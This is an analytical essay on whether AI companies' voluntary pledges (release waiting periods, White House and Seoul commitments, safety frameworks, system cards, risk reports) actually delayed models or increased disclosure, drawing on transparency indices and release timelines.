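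Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate delays to a later milestone, superintelligence. They found that the 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The effect is modest because researchers keep working with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

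A rough check suggests these figures are reasonable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude follow once AI starts improving itself rapidly. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days if research stopped completely during each one. Because research continues, 37 days is plausible. Häggström thinks the offer is hopelessly small and compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

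The AI Futures Project wants AI companies to pause research as soon as possible, so it might be inclined to find Anthropic's measures too small. But Lifland praises the 14-day wait and admits that the figure for the training delay is slightly too low, which makes bias a less likely explanation. The bigger problem is uncertainty about the model, whose numbers can't be tested against a real case because nobody has watched AI automate its own research from start to finish.

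Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He is describing how much of its lead Anthropic gives up, while Lifland estimates how much later dangerous capabilities arrive, so the two views are compatible. If Anthropic leads by three months, it has given up about half its lead and postponed dangerous capabilities by perhaps three days. That is a lot to give up for such a small slowdown in AI, but the delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses it to make its weights much harder to steal.

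### Releases in autumn 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released or announced five models within 27 days. OpenAI launched Astra on the 3rd, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna followed on the 22nd, and Google announced Argon on the 30th. If a company had begun a 30-day hold on the day Astra launched, the other four models would have appeared before the hold ended.

The heads of these companies had endorsed pacing on 12 September. Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*, called this the first brake the industry had pulled on its own. Ten days after the endorsements, Anthropic and OpenAI launched three models between them on a single day. These dates do not suggest that either company had slowed down, but they are only indirect evidence of how fast capabilities advance, and the models were presumably finished before the endorsements.

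The gaps between releases vary so much that a 13-day delay can't be detected unless someone recorded the planned release date. OpenAI's general release of GPT-5.6 and the launch of Astra were 56 days apart, and OpenAI's next two models came 19 days later.

Progress inside the companies may also have sped up. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News. At that rate, a six-week delay holds back roughly as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have in 2025. An agreement with a fixed review period will therefore hold back more progress each year, and companies will have a stronger reason to break it.

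### Who caused the delays

In five of the cases, the company itself chose to delay: OpenAI's open-weight model in 2025; Mythos Preview; OpenAI's summer slowdown and the release of Astra; OpenAI's September delay; and Anthropic's November measures, counted as one. Government pressure caused two more: the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the hold on GPT-5.6. The 2023 letter did not lead to a pause, and the Argon case is unconfirmed.

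No case belongs in the group of delays caused by an agreement among companies.

Some of these classifications are debatable. OpenAI may have told the government about Astra partly because of what had happened in June, and Anthropic may have found it easier to delay training after its rivals had endorsed pacing. But reclassifying either case would still not provide an example of a company that held a model because it had promised another company it would.

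None of the companies' joint commitments so far contains a review window, so none could have required a hold of a fixed length. The count of zero therefore doesn't show that a promise to hold releases for a fixed period would fail. Companies have delayed models for their own reasons or when a government pressured them, but it is not yet known whether they would do so to keep a promise to each other.

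## Judging whether companies disclosed more

It is easier to find out whether a company published a document than whether it delayed a model. Several groups of researchers have counted what AI companies publish, and some have compared it with what the companies promised. It is harder to determine what a company would have published without the promise.

### The White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test. It scored the 15 companies that signed in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. The team turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording. For each question, a company got a point only if it had published evidence by 31 December 2024. Two researchers scored all 480 answers separately and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team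 settled the rest.

Companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%. Recalculating both averages from the paper's company totals gives the same figures.

This doesn't show that signing early made a difference. Inflection signed in July and scored 37%, which is below the average of the September group. The other six July signatories are the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, and they averaged 74%. So the gap is mostly between the big frontier developers and the other signatories. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business already fitted the commitments better. Some commitments also made little sense for the others, such as protecting model weights at companies that mostly don't build models.

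| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarking and tracing AI-made content | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
| Information sharing | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Model-weight security | 23% |

The watermarking score is too generous, since half the companies don't make audio or images and got most of those points automatically. Model-weight security scores lowest, although the paper also gives a second average for it, 17%. The two averages differ because Palantir, a data-analysis company, gets no points in the text and full marks in the table. Companies have some reason to keep quiet about security, so a few of those that scored zero may guard their weights well.

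The averages also combine easy promises with hard ones. All 16 companies got a point for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, because of their testing agreements. All 16 described what their models could do, which helps sales, but only five published safety evaluations.

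### Safety frameworks after Seoul

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because each company agreed to publish a safety framework by a set deadline, the French summit, which took place in February 2025. Three of the original 16 signatories (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) had detailed policies before they signed, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024).

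By March 2025, four more companies had signed, bringing the total to 20. METR counted twelve that month that had kept the promise by producing a framework. Its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that hadn't: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The other two were IBM, which had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, whose framework was for AI that runs on its devices. METR still counted twelve in December 2025.

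The timing of the companies' safety frameworks is the best evidence so far that a joint promise led to disclosure. Nine frameworks appeared in the ten months after Seoul, including those of Meta, Microsoft and Amazon in the month of the Paris summit, which was the deadline. Then the count stopped rising. If companies had just been getting more open, a few more frameworks would probably have appeared after the deadline. No American law required one yet, although the EU's AI Act had already passed and some companies may have been preparing for it.

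Counting frameworks doesn't show whether they are good or getting weaker. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026. Anthropic had a published framework throughout, even after it dropped its promise to pause. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) concludes that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned such promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

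### Two indices over time

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, on topics ranging from training data to how customers use the model. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025.

The fall in 2025 is hard to interpret. The researchers kept only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged and made several of the others stricter. In 2024, a company could get a point for any clear description of several of its model's capabilities, but in 2025 it had to list the ones it had specifically trained the model to have. Companies also cooperated less. Fourteen wrote their own reports for the 2024 edition but only seven for 2025, so the researchers had to collect the evidence on six others, including Anthropic. Still, some of the decline reflects a real drop in disclosure. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer,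 published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 and stopped doing so in 2025.

Most of the index's indicators have little to do with danger. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, although METR doesn't count it among the companies with a safety framework. The results on testing are more useful to someone drafting a review agreement. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' capabilities, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at release.

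Wan and colleagues also got companies to publish information by asking for it. In 2024, companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators each. In 2025, eight of the 13 companies disclosed how they protect model weights, and some did so because of the index. This suggests that companies disclose more when they are given specific questions and a deadline than when they make a general promise to be transparent, though companies that answer researchers' questions are probably more willing to disclose in the first place.

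The *AI Safety Index* covers nine companies and 37 indicators. Seven experts graded the companies in six areas, using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Eight of the nine were also graded in the previous edition, in December 2025. Since then, Meta's grade has risen, the grades of OpenAI, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), xAI and DeepSeek have fallen, and the other three haven't changed. Kulp (2025) reported in *It's 'kind of jarring'* that Meta, DeepSeek and xAI had some of the worst possible grades for existential safety, which concerns plans for keeping control of extremely capable AI. All three got an F in that area in 2026.

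These grades mainly measure safety, and only one of the six areas they cover is information sharing. In that area, Anthropic got a B+ and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a B−. Even those grades can't show whether pledges work, because signing up is itself part of what earns a better grade. Five of the area's ten indicators record whether a company has joined a voluntary scheme, endorsed a statement or answered the institute's survey.

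For the first time, xAI did not answer the survey, which is one clear change in disclosure. The Future of Life Institute also found that Mistral and Z.ai had still not published the frameworks they promised in Seoul more than two years earlier.

### Late and missing system cards

A safety report is much less useful if it comes out after everyone has started using the model. These are some of the better-known cases:

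| Model | First available | Safety document | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research agent | 2 February 2025 | System card 23 days later | The first release was limited to subscribers on its most expensive plan |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Six-page model card 22 days later | The model was experimental |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No system card | It wasn't a frontier model |
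| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Model card 42 days later | None, though an adviser said xAI had tested for dangerous capabilities |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | System card at launch, with a sabotage risk report to follow | Anthropic announced the order in advance |

The White House text partly supports OpenAI's explanation for GPT-4.1, because it covers only models more powerful than the industry frontier. Google's explanation is weaker, because Google let anyone use the "experimental" model for free within days. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments over Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google replied that it was keeping them. The Seoul text couldn't settle the dispute because it sets no deadline for reporting on a particular model. xAI had signed the Seoul commitments but not the White House ones, so it had never promised a report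 on each major model.

The Opus 4.6 case is milder because the system card came out with the model, and Anthropic had said that the sabotage report would follow "shortly after the launch". But the sabotage report still came too late for anyone to use it to argue against the launch. Google also published its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon after announcing the model, but whether the report was late depends on whether giving trusted partners access counts as a release.

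An agreement could avoid most of these arguments by making the system card due when anyone other than staff and safety testers gets access to the model, whatever the company calls the release. A company that isn't ready could publish a short version listing the tests it has finished and the ones it hasn't.

### When Anthropic disclosed more than it had to

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report that included several disclosures no joint commitment required. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic had built a model more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic has no plans to release it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very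 low" to "low".

The most embarrassing disclosure was that for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's contractors used its models without the classifiers meant to stop the models from helping anyone make a biological weapon.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz writes that he was wrong to be sceptical of these reports, because Anthropic was revealing a lot that it didn't have to. He adds that this holds only if Anthropic isn't silently leaving out the worst. The report is also limited to three subjects, which *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* lists as misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons.

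Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months because of its own policy, so they are evidence that a company can disclose a lot when it chooses to, but not that an agreement with rivals would make it do so.

Readers also have to trust Anthropic about what it removes. In one earlier report, Anthropic redacted an entire appendix, including its title. Redactions are easier to trust if an outsider has seen the removed text. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on a version of the February 2026 report with five passages that the public didn't get. For its *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic also asked METR whether the redactions were appropriate. An agreement could make it standard to ask the reviewer this and let the reviewer publish the answer.

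### Published words and actual conduct

The missing classifiers show how a score can mislead. Anthropic ranked first in both the December 2025 and the summer 2026 editions of the *AI Safety Index*, and the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence for both before the August report came out. The experts graded safeguards that Anthropic had described in public, but part of the company's traffic didn't have them. The institute admits that it can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are true.

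Scoring a company on its written policies can also underestimate how much it discloses. OpenAI told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident. Seven weeks after the institute stopped collecting evidence, OpenAI publicly disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

Companies that disclose problems can also look worse than those that don't. If Anthropic loses marks for its missing classifiers and a rival with the same problem says nothing, the rival will rank higher on the index. Researchers could partly correct for this by scoring the severity of a problem separately from whether the company reported it unprompted.

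None of these studies can measure private sharing. Members of the Frontier Model Forum are known to exchange warnings, but the Forum hasn't said which companies shared what. A company that privately warns every rival about a new jailbreak gets the same score as one that belongs to the Forum but shares nothing. An outside body with access to the exchanges could publish how many warnings each company sent without revealing their contents.

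### Separating the pledge from everything else

Companies that sign a pledge may have been more open to begin with, as the three early frameworks show. Since 2025, laws have also begun to require some of the same documents, and the *AI Safety Index* links the fuller frameworks of 2026 to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe. A framework published in early 2025 is therefore much better evidence about the effect of the Seoul commitments than one published in 2026.

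As with release delays, researchers can compare companies that signed with companies that didn't. For disclosure, they can also compare the items that the pledge covers with items that it doesn't. Here is an example with made-up numbers for the share of items that companies publish:

| | Items in the pledge | Other items |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that signed | 40%, rising to 70% | 40%, rising to 55% |
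| Companies that didn't | 30%, rising to 40% | 30%, rising to 38% |

The companies that signed published 30 points more of what they had promised, but also 15 points more of everything else, so they were becoming more open in general. Subtracting that general increase leaves 15 points. Among the companies that didn't sign, the same difference was 2 points, perhaps because customers had started asking for the items in the pledge. The pledge therefore explains about 13 of the 30 points. Researchers would have to exclude anything that a law had started to require in the meantime, or they would credit the pledge with the law's effect.

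Nobody can tell from the existing White House scores whether companies disclosed more after signing, because Wang and colleagues scored each company only once. But their 30 questions are public, and somebody could apply them to archived copies of the companies' websites from June 2023, before anyone had signed. That would at least show which companies changed. Finding a comparison group of companies that hadn't signed would be harder, since almost every large American developer signed within a few months.

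The White House accord of September 2026 offers a better opportunity. Six companies signed it, while Amazon and Microsoft, which also build advanced models, did not. Researchers could record what all eight have in place now, and then again after the first deadlines on 31 December and 31 January. Safety frameworks would be an unreliable measure of the accord's effect, because New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to have them starting 1 January, whether or not they signed.

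The promise to hire an external auditor is a more useful test, because the first state requirement for independent audits of these companies, in Illinois, doesn't take effect until 2028. Anthropic and OpenAI already had outside evaluators, so what Google, Meta and xAI do will be more informative. If those three hire auditors by the deadline and Amazon and Microsoft don't, the accord is probably a large part of the reason. If all five do, they may just be preparing for the Illinois requirement.
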